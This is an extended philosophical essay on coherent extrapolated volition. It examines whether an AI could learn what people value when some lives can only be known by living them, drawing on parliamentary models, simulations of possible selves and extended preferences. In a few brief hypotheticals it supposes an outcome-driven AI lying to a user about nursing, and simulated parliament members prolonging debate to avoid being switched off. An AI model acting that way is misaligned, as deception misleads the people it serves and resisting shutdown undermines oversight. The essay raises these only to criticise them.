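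Small online experiments by Zimmerman and Ullman suggest that many people would side with Derek. Participants imagined choosing between two doors, one leading to five minutes of petting a puppy and the other to five minutes of mild electric shocks. When offered a button that would make the puppy even more enjoyable for those five minutes, 71% said they would press it. Only 31 of 64 said they would press a button that would instead make the shocks more enjoyable than the puppy, even though pressing it would give them a better time.

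In another experiment, 107 people imagined a device that could make them happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. Thirty chose to be happier, 23 chose to be more intelligent, and the other 54 chose to stay as they were. They answered quickly, and some might choose differently if the device were real. But nobody had to predict how the device would affect their happiness, because the experimenters told them. An AI that considered only how happy people would be afterwards would have made all 107 less intelligent, including the 77 who had turned that option down.

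## Can a CEV procedure work without an adviser who has lived every life?

A full-information theory needs an adviser who knows what all of Ruth's possible lives are like, but CEV may not need one. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) make this case in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a tidied-up version of the forum post that compared CEV with ideal-adviser theories.

They rely on the difference between a definition of what is valuable for someone, which must give a clear and plausible answer in every case, and a procedure such as personal CEV, which need only be reasonably accurate. An early AI would use personal CEV to decide what sort of superintelligence to create, and it would succeed if people ended up with what Yudkowsky calls a Nice Place to Live. It could still succeed even if it wrongly concluded that Ruth would be slightly happier in Pittsburgh than in Philadelphia.

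This may demand too much of definitions. One reader of the post replied that a good theory of heaps of sand should be vague, because there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. Similarly, a definition of Ruth's good needn't rank the farm above nursing if neither is clearly better for her, though any ranking it does give must be correct.

A procedure can make such mistakes, but it needs something to approximate. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky compares CEV to a chess program. Telling the program to make wise moves doesn't help, but a programmer can write down exactly what counts as winning, define perfect play as a search through every possible continuation, and build a program that approximates that search on a real computer. Yudkowsky wants CEV to give an AI a target it can approximate in the same way. A chess programmer, however, can test the approximation by having the program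 play. Ruth will lead only one of her lives, so nobody can check most of what an AI predicts about the others.

### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson test one family of procedures, the parliamentary model, which they adapt from Nick Bostrom's proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different ages and following different paths through life. It appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote on what to recommend and can trade votes.

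Suppose one member is a Ruth who stayed on the farm and another is a Ruth who became a nurse. They have to decide where the actual Ruth should live and whether she should remain in the Amish church. The nurse cares more about where Ruth lives and the farmer cares more about the church, so the farmer can vote for Philadelphia in return for the nurse's vote for Ruth to remain in the church.

Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that this model avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting and trading solve the problem of too many voices by producing a single recommendation. The two objections to the amnesia model don't apply, because each member lives one life and never has to recover other members' memories. They don't claim to answer the fourth objection, that an adviser used to a much better life might think the actual person better off dead. A member who had led such a life could still vote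 that way.

Yudkowsky dismisses the first objection more quickly, saying there are never too many voices, only as many as the available hardware can model. This addresses the number of advisers but not Sobel's worry that they might disagree. A parliament combines their views, but the result may depend on the voting rule. Another reader asked why a vote should settle what is good for one person when people don't accept a vote as the final answer to how to compare different people's well-being.

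In reply, Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the model may fail as an account of what value is, but say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted. This seems right, since Ruth could learn a good deal from hearing the farmer and the nurse argue, even if she didn't think their vote should bind her.

Muehlhauser and Williamson also concede that the model has a drawback. If Sobel is right that people can judge some lives only by living them, no member can compare her own life with all the others. The farmer has never worked on a ward, and the nurse has never grown old among her neighbours. They say this might be fatal to a definition. A procedure could still work, but only if the members know enough between them to bring about a good result.

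Trading votes adds to the problem because it can lead the members to recommend a life that none of them has tried. Neither the farmer nor the nurse has lived in Philadelphia as a practising member of the Amish church, and that life may be lonely. The AI could simulate a Ruth who lives this way and give her a seat, but the next bargain might produce another untried combination.

The AI must also decide which versions of Ruth sit in the parliament. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce an insane majority. Random choice can go wrong even if everyone is sane. Suppose staying on the farm settles the rest of Ruth's life, while leaving leads to nine further choices between two options. There is then one life on the farm and 512 elsewhere, so a parliament of twenty random members has only about a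 4% chance of including the farmer. The AI could instead choose members according to how likely Ruth is to lead each life. But if she is 95% likely to stay, nearly all the seats will go to farmers, and the parliament will mostly tell her to do what she would have done anyway.

### When the members' ignorance is uneven

Members who know little about one another's lives can still pick the best life. Suppose three versions of a man have become a monk, a parent and a kayaking guide, and these lives are truly worth 70, 80 and 60 to him. Each version scores his own life correctly and the other two 30 points too low.

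| | Monk (M) | Parent (P) | Guide (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| The monk's scores | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| The parent's scores | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| The guide's scores | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 180 | 120 |

The parent's life wins, as it should, even though six of the nine scores are badly wrong. The errors don't change the ranking because the members underrate every life by the same amount.

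Now suppose that the monk and the guide can easily imagine the broken nights and the expense of raising children, but not how much they would love a child of their own. They each give the parent's life 20 points, which is 60 too low. Its total falls to 20 + 80 + 20 = 120, and the monk's life wins with 150. The parliament therefore recommends the wrong life, even though nobody lied or miscounted.

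In this example the parent's life can't win if outsiders underrate it by at least 15 points more than they underrate the monk's. Adding members makes the vote less reliable. In a parliament of 100, with one member for each life, 99 of the 100 scores for each life come from people who haven't lived it, and the 15-point threshold falls to about 10. The vote is therefore reliable only when the members are about equally ignorant of all the lives, or when the best life is far ahead.

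There is little reason to expect people to be equally ignorant of all the lives they haven't lived. A monk who has been on camping holidays can probably imagine a kayaking guide's life better than a parent's. If people tend to undervalue what they can't imagine, as healthy people seem to undervalue life with some illnesses, the parliament will be biased against the lives that are hardest to appreciate from outside, which are the ones the argument from experience is about.

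The AI could count only the score each member gives his own life. The parent's life would then win with 80, against 70 and 60, even if the other members knew little about it. But a version of the man who was addicted to heroin might score his own life at 95, and the parliament would then recommend addiction. The rule also works only if the monk's 70 and the parent's 80 are on the same scale, which is the problem Pettigrew raised for averaging the values of different selves.

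The AI could also correct the outsiders' scores by adding back what they leave out. But to know that outsiders underrate the parent's life by 60 points, it would already have to know what that life is worth, and then it wouldn't need the vote.

### Judging new lives by present values

Yudkowsky calls Bostrom's parliament the best model yet for combining several voices. He also has another reply to the demand for experience, in which the AI builds an abstract model of the person's values and makes them consistent. The AI then uses the model to judge, by the person's present values, descriptions of lives the person might lead, as in Yudkowsky's answer to the heroin example. The model doesn't experience these lives, so there are no memories to lose or recover.

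The AI would also keep track of how uncertain its results are. In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky calls this uncertainty "spread". If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI can't predict, their volition is spread between wanting one and not wanting one. He calls inconsistency "muddle", as when someone who gets a banana won't want it but would complain if they didn't get one. The person in Bykvist's example, who would regret both marriage and single life, is muddled in this sense. Where spread is large, CEV should keep options open. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should set the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

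This is a sensible way to handle lives that nobody can foresee. If the AI can't tell whether Ruth would welcome three centuries of life, it needn't push her towards or away from them. But spread includes only the uncertainty that the AI recognises. An AI that has learned about parenthood from people without children might predict that Ruth would rate it between 45 and 55, when she would rate it at 80. Its spread would be small and so wouldn't prompt it to ask for help.

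Many of Ruth's values are about experiences, and Yudkowsky admits that these pose a harder problem. For example, she doesn't want to be lonely, and she wants her children to enjoy their childhood. To apply these values, the AI's model of her has to assign value to conscious experiences, but Yudkowsky doesn't want the model itself to be conscious. He says he has no good idea how to build such a model, and compares the task to working out how things get wet without modelling any water.

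The AI can partly work out how someone would value a new experience by describing it in terms of familiar ones. Suppose Ruth once sat up for a week with a sick brother. The AI could represent a night on the ward as similar to one of those nights, but with twenty patients and somebody else in charge. Ruth already has feelings about that week, so the AI can use them to estimate how she would value the ward without feeling anything itself. The AI is then doing what Kind calls imaginative scaffolding on Ruth's behalf.

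It works less well when Ruth has had no similar experience. Her present values may imply nothing definite about a new sense or the moods of someone who has lived for 300 years. The AI would then have to predict how she would react, and an accurate prediction might require simulating her brain in detail during the experience.

### When a model of a person is a person

Detailed simulation could give the AI the knowledge that an abstract model leaves out, but it might do so by creating someone who has the experience. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky explains how this could happen by accident. Early astronomers predicted the movements of the planets with cycles and epicycles, which didn't much resemble the solar system. Later astronomers predicted them much more accurately by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified version of each planet would be. An AI that looks for the most accurate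 way to predict a human being may likewise arrive at a detailed working copy. If asked whether it was conscious, a copy of Yudkowsky would say yes for much the same reasons that he does.

The AI might create and discard many of these copies, because it would compare many hypotheses about each person. Yudkowsky imagines trillions of models that are people and die when the AI rejects them. He doesn't think programmers can prevent this just by calling a model abstract, since the parts they label that way still interact inside the computer, and the system as a whole may be sentient. This is a problem for his own reply to Sobel, which depends on keeping the model abstract.

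Yudkowsky suggests giving the AI a test he calls a nonperson predicate. It must output 1 for anything that is a person, and may output 0 or 1 for anything that isn't. If the output is 0, the AI can safely run the model. A test that always outputs 1 meets the definition but is useless because it forbids every model. A useful test would quickly clear models of weather, traffic and chess. He says he has no useful test to offer. Even a fairly good one might not help CEV much, because CEV depends on models of people, which are the hardest to clear.

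When a reader asked why the AI couldn't work the problem out for itself, Yudkowsky answered that it would first have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. He accepted another reader's compromise, which let the AI reason about a forbidden model's general properties as long as it never ran the model. An engineer can work out that a bridge will fall under a given load without building it. But such reasoning might again leave out the details that determine how Ruth would react.

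Simulating all of a person's possible lives could do enormous moral harm. Advising Ruth alone would take 1,024 simulated lives, which add up to more than 61,000 years of experience. Doing the same for eight billion people would take about 8 trillion lives. Many of these simulated people might be glad to have lived, but the AI could learn at first hand that a life would be unbearable only by making someone live it.

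According to a summary of Yudkowsky's essay *Nonsentient Optimizers*, anyone who creates a new kind of person must make sure it has a life worth living. If this principle also covers simulated copies of Ruth, it forbids simulating the lives she most needs warning about. The AI would also have to decide what to do with the copies afterwards. Switching them off may be killing them, and members of a parliament who knew this would have a reason to prolong the debate as long as possible.

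How serious this is depends on what consciousness is. Suppose the AI simulates in detail a Ruth who spends forty years as a nurse.

| What consciousness requires | Is the simulated nurse conscious? | What the AI can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right pattern of information processing | Yes | How Ruth would judge nursing, but someone has to live through it |
| Living tissue, although a computer can reproduce everything people say and do | No | How Ruth would judge nursing, and nobody lives through it |
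| Living tissue, which also affects people's judgements in ways a computer can't reproduce | No | Nothing reliable, because the predictions fail |

The second possibility is the best one for CEV. A procedure only needs the simulated nurse to reach the verdict that a real Ruth would have reached. A defender of a full-information theory might complain that the simulated nurse doesn't know what nursing is like, because she feels nothing, but the procedure doesn't require her to know. Yudkowsky expects the third possibility to do no harm either, since the AI would notice early that it couldn't predict people's moral judgements, and the attempt would stop. This is plausible for everyday judgements but less reassuring for lives that nobody has led, because there are no human judgements to compare with the predictions.

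The builders probably won't know which possibility is true. If they thought there was a 10% chance that simulated people are conscious, running all of Ruth's lives would create about 102 conscious people in expectation. They could reduce this number by simulating fewer lives, or only the parts of each life that matter most to the choice. But they would have to decide in advance which parts matter, and that is hard to judge for a life they have never lived.

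### Comparing different people's lives

CEV needs more than a perfect model of each person, because it has to combine the wishes of everyone alive. Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead. He rejected this as a starting point because the programmers would have to set permanent rules for how people's wishes interact, and separate individuals would have no way to rewrite those rules together. A collective process could always hand decisions back to individuals if people wanted that.

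A collective process has to compare the strength of people's wishes, because under Yudkowsky's rules for coherence a strong wish of a few people can outweigh a weak wish of many. The AI therefore needs to know whether Ruth's wish is stronger than a stranger's. In an easy case from Arbital, two people ask for juice and there is no kind that both like. It helps to find a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and to toss a coin if necessary over who gets their favourite. Deciding whether to abolish ageing is much harder, because abolishing it could make some lives far better and others far worse, in ways that nobody has experienced.

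Bargaining might make these comparisons unnecessary, because each side has to know only what it would accept, but the outcome depends on what would happen if the talks failed. In Bostrom's original proposal, each member would then have a chance of becoming dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with identifying the problem with this. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to live in Hell, and an ordinary person values Heaven at +1, Hell at −100 and nothing at all at 0. If the talks fail, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so it would be rational for them to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create Hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

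Economists have tried to compare lives by asking which person's life people would rather have. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, examine whether this can rescue theories on which a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. We can't tell from their separate rankings whether Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish. But Makena might also have a preference between being herself eating meat and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. This is an extended preference, and a complete set of them would put everyone's lives in a single ranking.

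Makena can't be Laurence, but Greaves and Lederman think her preference about being Laurence still makes sense, because people can have preferences about things they know aren't so. A sick woman can prefer to be well, and Makena can similarly prefer to be someone else without being confused about who she is.

John Harsanyi, an economist who helped develop the idea, thought that all rational, fully informed people would have the same extended preferences. If two people seemed to disagree, he thought the descriptions of the lives must have left out what caused each person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman reject this, using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, so she would rather be an academic who loves academic work than a banker who loves banking. Neil values money more and would rather be the banker. They still disagree when the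 descriptions include what caused the academic's and the banker's tastes.

More vivid experience of each other's lives might not make people agree. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that to judge a life as Olga, Neil must imagine becoming Olga, and so must share her preferences about it. Greaves and Lederman answer that Neil could imagine exactly what Olga's life is like and still react to it differently. If they are right, giving everyone perfect knowledge of what everyone else's life is like would not be enough to make a CEV cohere.

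### A trilemma for extended preferences

Combining these conflicting preferences can lead to a contradiction. Suppose Olga would be a more successful banker than Neil, and Neil a more successful academic than Olga. Everyone would therefore rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and Neil the academic than Olga the academic. The following principles then rank the lives in a circle.

| The better life | The worse life | Why |
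|---|---|---|
| Olga the academic | Olga the banker | Olga prefers it for herself |
| Olga the banker | Neil the banker | Everyone prefers it |
| Neil the banker | Neil the academic | Neil prefers it for himself |
| Neil the academic | Olga the academic | Everyone prefers it |

A theory could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to accept Olga's ranking of her own possible lives and Neil's ranking of his. Nobody could then consistently hold all the preferences in the table. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of handling this requirement has an unwelcome result.

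If being rational and informed means only knowing the facts and being consistent, people can be both and still reject the requirement. Neil may think so little of academic values that, if he had to be Olga, he would rather work in a bank and leave those values unsatisfied. The theory can then avoid the circle only by sometimes overriding what people want for their own lives, even though its supporters set out to respect those wants.

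A stronger view of rationality holds that if one life is at least as good as another, informed people will prefer it or be indifferent. On this view, they must accept Olga's ranking of her own lives. But if informed people strictly disagree about which of two lives is better, the lives are incomparable. If a single informed person thought education was bad for people, an educated life would be neither better than nor equal to an otherwise identical uneducated one.

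The theory could instead require informed people's preferences to exactly match the facts about which lives are better, so that they all agree. But then we couldn't work out what a fully informed Robert would want by studying Robert alone. His informed preferences might change if Sarah had never existed, only because he would no longer have to agree with her. The theory also becomes circular, because it explains what is better by what rational people prefer, and counts people as rational partly because they prefer what is better.

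CEV can accommodate some of these results more easily than a theory of well-being can. It doesn't need unanimous agreement, so one opponent of education couldn't block everyone else. When lives really are incomparable, the AI can leave things as they are, although if the disagreement were about ageing, people would go on ageing. Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, so he already accepts that Robert's extrapolated wishes may depend on Sarah. But that influence would come from arguments and friendships that might change Robert's mind, whereas a rule that counts him as irrational until he agrees guarantees the result. An extrapolation in which people grow up together might still end with Olga and Neil disagreeing.

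Greaves and Lederman sketch two other ways to compare people. The first uses positions in each person's ranking. If everyone ranks the same hundred possible worlds, Olga's tenth choice is as good for her as Neil's tenth is for him. This implies everyone is equally well off in their favourite world, even someone who would be in constant pain in all hundred. The second assumes there are basic facts about how strongly different people want things. Yudkowsky's rules for coherence seem to rely on such facts, and an AI that could read people's brains might be well placed to find them, if they exist.

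A parliament of one person's possible selves also faces the problem of comparing people. Greaves and Lederman suggest that a theory of extended preferences could treat someone before and after a fundamental change of values as two individuals, so that a method that works for comparing Olga with Neil could also compare the monk with the parent. But if the method fails for the first pair, it may also fail for the second. The monk might imagine perfectly what it is like to love a child and still prefer the life he has led.

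## How could the target be changed to take experience into account?

The monk and the parent might still disagree after each had learned exactly what the other's life is like. If they did, a target that depends on a single informed verdict would give an AI nothing to aim for. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several ways to change the target, and each gives up a different part of the argument from experience. Most of these changes still require someone to know what the lives in question are like.

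### Leaving some lives unranked

Premise 3 of the argument is that no single standpoint can contain everything experience teaches and still represent the person. A defender can accept this and use several standpoints, each belonging to a different informed version of the person, and count one life as better than another only if every version prefers it. Suppose there are two such versions. One ranks life x above y and y above z, and the other ranks y above x and x above z. Both rank z last, so z counts as the worst of the three. They disagree about x and y, so neither counts as better than the other, and the person may choose either.

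This is different from a tie. If a monk's life and a parent's life were exactly equal in value, adding a week's holiday to the monk's life would make it better than the parent's. It seems more likely that the choice would be just as hard as before.

Idealised selves who disagree a great deal can still provide some guidance. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can, so devoting his life to this would be a mistake. Such agreement would also rule out drinking bleach, but it is much less likely to settle whether Ruth should stay on the farm.

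How often the selves agree depends heavily on how many of them there are. Suppose that for any two lives, each informed self has a fixed chance of taking the usual view, independently of the others. The table shows how often all of them would agree.

| Number of informed selves | Each has a 99% chance of taking the usual view | Each has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
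| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

Real selves would share a past, so they would agree about easy cases more often than this. But if Ruth had one adviser for each of her 1,024 lives, a few eccentric advisers could leave most pairs of lives unranked.

Requiring only 90% agreement would help, but it can produce circular preferences. For example, ten selves could rank ten lives, A to J, so that the first self ranks them in alphabetical order, the second starts at B and puts A last, the third starts at C and puts A and B last, and so on. Nine of the ten selves prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and so on down to J, but nine also prefer J to A.

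Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, gives a reason to expect many unranked lives. Information can remove options, as when someone learns that their gin is really petrol, but it can also add them, as when someone who would love kiwi fruit first hears of it. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and interesting work, and above all wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology or, if only her desires count, an eco-terrorist. Horne thinks it is sensible to toss a coin between two breakfast cereals, but not between lives as different as these.

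Leaving lives unranked also does not address premise 2, that the idealised standpoint must contain what only experience teaches. Suppose z is a life lasting three centuries, and both informed selves have lived for eighty years. They may rank z last only because neither knows what it is like. Ignorance can also cause disagreement. If the farmer prefers farming and the nurse prefers nursing because each knows only her own life, it would be a mistake to conclude that neither life is better.

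An AI could at least keep a record of what it doesn't know. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes ranges of values among the ways to represent preferences that don't rank everything. The AI might value the farm at 50 to 70, nursing at 55 to 80, and years in prison at 5 to 15. It would then rank prison last but not rank the farm and nursing against each other. A range could be wide because Ruth's values conflict or because the AI hasn't been told enough about nursing. More experience should narrow the range in the second case but might not in the first.

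### Asking for less information

Another way out is to reject premise 2 and let people's good depend on desires that are less than fully informed. Murphy (1999) goes furthest in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, where he argues that full-information theorists have no adequate reason to require better information and should go back to actual desires. His theory has no ideal adviser, so nobody needs to ask what the adviser has experienced.

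Murphy holds that the simple theory can deal with desires based on false beliefs, which would cover the apparent counterexample of the thirsty person who reaches for the bleach. A plausible explanation is that the person really wants water, and bleach wouldn't satisfy that desire. Carlsmith has a similar example in which Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, without knowing that Doggo is a robot with no feelings. We don't need to idealise Alfred's desires to see that he is trying to make a puppy happy and failing.

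But Carlsmith observes that people who idealise their values usually want to correct more than mistakes about how to get what they want. Denny knows that he could probably save several lives by giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Harriet wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want it. Neither has a false belief that an AI could correct. An AI that served their actual desires might order Denny's piano, and it would need some further reason to give Harriet's wish to be kinder more weight than her malice.

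The simple theory also has trouble with good things that people have never thought of wanting. It implies that someone with no desire for pineapple gains nothing by eating it, unless it satisfies a broader desire, such as a desire for tasty food. Horne thinks it would be unduly impoverishing to limit people's good to the options they know about. Murphy's defender can reasonably reply that Ruth has a broader desire for a satisfying life, even if she has never wanted to be a nurse. Ruth's good would then no longer depend on an adviser who had lived every life. An AI trying to serve her would still need to know what different lives would be like for her, to find out which would satisfy her, but this is an improvement because the AI could do useful work with imperfect knowledge.

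A less extreme change is to idealise the person only moderately. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how events would have gone if something had been different. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is and cannot alter its own mind. He trusts it more than "galaxy Joe", an idealised self with a brain the size of a galaxy, partly because he can imagine what the ghost is like. A ghost of Ruth could watch every shift she would work as a nurse and every evening she would spend alone. It would have better evidence about that life than any written report could give, but it would not have lived it.

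It is also hard to say how much idealisation is enough. Carlsmith considers defining what is valuable for him as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years. An arbitrary limit is acceptable in a procedure, such as a court giving lawyers three weeks to submit evidence, but harder to accept in a definition. If we define Ruth's good by what she would want after living in Philadelphia, nursing might be good for her if we specify one year there and bad for her if we specify five.

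### Letting the person choose an ideal self

Rosati doubted that a greatly changed adviser could have any authority over the person advised. One answer is that an adviser has authority over Ruth if Ruth appoints her, however different the two have become. This rejects the last part of premise 3. Horne defends a version called the trusteeship solution. Suppose Ruth could see all her possible ideal selves, each fully informed and consistent, and choose which one to be. On Horne's view, she should do whatever that self would want her to do.

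The chosen self acts as a trustee, using her own judgement of Ruth's interests, rather than as a delegate who repeats what Ruth wants now. In Pettigrew's terms, Ruth gives all the weight to one possible self. Horne prefers this to the parliamentary model, in which the ideal selves vote, because most people could never work out how the vote would go. They might also reasonably be unmoved by the result, since the winning selves could have voted the same way for incompatible reasons.

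Horne leaves the final decision to Ruth as she is. This may seem odd, since the point of idealising was that people are ignorant and inconsistent, but Horne answers that all the candidates are already informed and consistent, so those standards can't decide between them. Choosing the candidate most like Ruth today instead would give her present outlook a special importance that the theory hasn't justified.

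Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from a stranger case. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. He says this is a bit like happiness and abstract jazz, but that the present Joe couldn't understand it. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he can already see would be good, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith finds no obvious way to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien with unrelated values. He decides to treat all his possible selves as candidate advisers, and to take responsibility for how far he defers to any of them.

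Ruth still seems to need experience to make this choice. To choose the nurse because of what nursing is like, she has to know what it is like. Horne asks us to suppose she is aware of every candidate, while granting that nobody could be. If she is aware of them through descriptions, her upbringing will affect how she imagines them, as Sobel said of the report model. If she has to live as each of them first, she will no longer be the Ruth who was supposed to choose.

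People do choose trustees without sharing their knowledge. A patient can choose a surgeon by survival rates, without learning surgery. But the patient and the surgeon agree about what counts as success, while the farmer and the nurse don't. Ruth could instead choose the candidate whose character she most admires. Horne points out that people already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they would dislike who they would become. This method needs little knowledge of what a life feels like, and it works well if one candidate is kind and the other is cruel, but Ruth may find the farmer and the nurse equally admirable.

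Horne also acknowledges that trusteeship solves the problem only if the actual person would make a definite choice. Carlsmith gives some reason to doubt this, since the method someone adopts for settling their values might depend on the weather, their breakfast, or the order in which they read certain books. Ruth might choose the nurse the day after a quarrel with her father and the farmer a week later.

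An AI could predict whom Ruth would choose, but that would be another extrapolation, with the same problems of framing and order. It could instead ask her, but it would have to decide how to present 1,024 candidates, and the presentation might determine her choice. Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create who a person is, which is a reason to ask. On that view, Ruth would still have to choose even if the AI predicted that she would approve afterwards. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The altruist can foresee endorsing egoism after reading it, but still has to decide whether that change would be insight or brainwashing.

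The drawback of this view is that Ruth can't be wrong about her choice in the way she can be wrong about what is in a glass. Idealising was appealing partly because it allowed for mistaken values.

### Trying things before deciding

We could let people have the experiences themselves instead of having an AI work out what they would learn from them. People would live in different ways, tell one another how it went, and change their minds before anyone did anything irreversible. Some philosophers call a long period of this kind the long reflection. This repair accepts premise 1 and mostly avoids premise 3, because no single mind has to contain what everyone learns. An AI would only have to prevent disasters and premature commitments, which requires far fewer comparisons between lives.

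Many Amish communities already do something similar by giving teenagers more freedom before they decide whether to be baptised. The teenagers learn some things first-hand that no description would teach them. But they won't learn much about what forty years of nursing in Philadelphia would be like from a few years of weekends with friends from the same community.

Learning what something is like by trying it takes as long as the experience itself. Someone who is thirty today won't know what it is like to be three hundred for another 270 years. Waiting for the results before offering a treatment for ageing would also be irreversible for many people, because about 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases of old age. Volunteers could start treatment at once and stop if they disliked it. That would make the decision reversible for each of them, but perhaps not for society,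 because rulers who no longer aged might never give up power.

What people learn would also depend on what they tried first. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, as preferences about an unfamiliar life would probably be. People also persist with failing plans because of what they have already invested. The people in a society could therefore grow attached to its first experiment and take their attachment as proof that the experiment had worked.

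Imitation can have a similar effect. Suppose a new settlement starts with one farmer and one nurse, and each newcomer takes up the occupation of a resident picked at random. The proportion of farmers eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Two settlements that start out identical could end up with 10% and 90% farmers, and the residents of both might believe that long experience had led them to that proportion.

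Running several experiments separately would reveal some of these accidents. If communities with different histories all came to value the same things, that would be much better evidence than one community's opinion. If they disagreed, the world would be in the same position as the farmer and the nurse, because the people in each community would know only their own way of life.

Moving in small steps, with people approving each one before taking the next, would make sudden mistakes less likely but wouldn't prevent gradual drift. If each step preserved 99% of what people had valued at the step before, a hundred steps would preserve only about 37% of the original values. Some of the loss might come from learning, but the people at the end would be poor judges of how much.

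Some lives, also, are ones that nobody will try or that people can't try without committing themselves. Few would volunteer for a life they expected to be miserable, even if they might be wrong about it, and a couple can't have a child as an experiment. A trial is reversible only if the person can go back and still wants to. If everyone who accepted Dracula's offer in Paul's example refused to change back, their refusal would be as hard to interpret as the vampires' advice. Participants could agree beforehand to change back after a year, whatever they wanted by then. We could then compare what they said as vampires with what they said afterwards, but enforcing the agreement would mean overruling people who knew more about being a vampire than anyone who hadn't tried it.

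### Aims that don't depend on idealised wishes

A designer could also accept the whole argument and stop using idealised wishes to define the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the "preferentist" approach, on which aligning an AI means getting it to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. They object that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, and that some of those values may not be comparable on one scale. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. There would be many AI systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system serving humanity's combined preferences.

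Suppose Ruth consults an AI careers adviser. The agreed standards might require it to give her accurate information, admit what it doesn't know, introduce her to nurses and former nurses, and not push her towards either choice. It could do all this without knowing what nursing is like or which life would be better for her. For individual decisions, this proposal comes closest to removing the AI's need for experiential knowledge.

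The people who negotiate the standards may still need experience. For example, standards for an AI companion should depend partly on what it is like to grow up and grow old with one, which nobody has done yet. People could revise the standards as they learned more, but this would again take time. The proposal also offers less guidance on the single, very powerful system for which Yudkowsky designed CEV. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not aim for such a system. If somebody built one anyway, the standards for a good assistant might not settle what it should do about ageing.

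*Position* objects that people with bad values might negotiate bad standards. It proposes instead that an AI should be as competent as possible at solving the user's actual problem, within fixed limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI may never relax these limits to be more successful, and it should refuse if it can't help within them.

The floor would prevent one misuse of predictions about experience. Suppose an AI predicts that Ruth would be glad to have become a nurse, but that she will leave the farm only if the AI exaggerates how much she would enjoy the first year. An AI that cared only about results might lie to her. According to *Position*, a CEV might also lie if it concluded that idealised humanity would endorse kind deceptions, whereas the floor forbids the lie whatever anyone would endorse.

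But the floor doesn't determine what Ruth should aim for. *Position* acknowledges that one could judge advice about education by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and it leaves that choice to the user. If Ruth wants a higher income, a competent AI can tell her how to get one. If she wants to know which life would be more worth living, she has to supply the standard herself, and she may be able to form it only by living one of those lives. *Position* also calls for AI systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. If those consequences include what it is like to live a particular life, this brings back premise 2 and a small idealised-reflection target above the floor.

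Laukkonen and colleagues propose that AI systems should actively support flourishing as well as respecting limits. Flourishing here includes health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships. A list like this would give an AI something to aim for without asking what an ideal adviser would want, but it wouldn't tell the AI how to choose between a life with closer relationships and one with a stronger sense of purpose. To avoid paternalism, Laukkonen and colleagues want users to decide what their systems should pursue. Ruth could ask for help in living up to her religious commitments, and an AI that did as she asked might never mention nursing. She would have authorised its guidance without knowing what she had left out.

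*Constructive Alignment* proposes to govern how people's preferences change, instead of satisfying the ones they have at a particular time. An AI would help keep those changes coherent, grounded in evidence and free from manipulation, and people should endorse them on reflection. This allows Ruth to learn from experience and come to want something new. The AI would still need to know whether the endorsement that matters is the one she gives before working on a ward or after.
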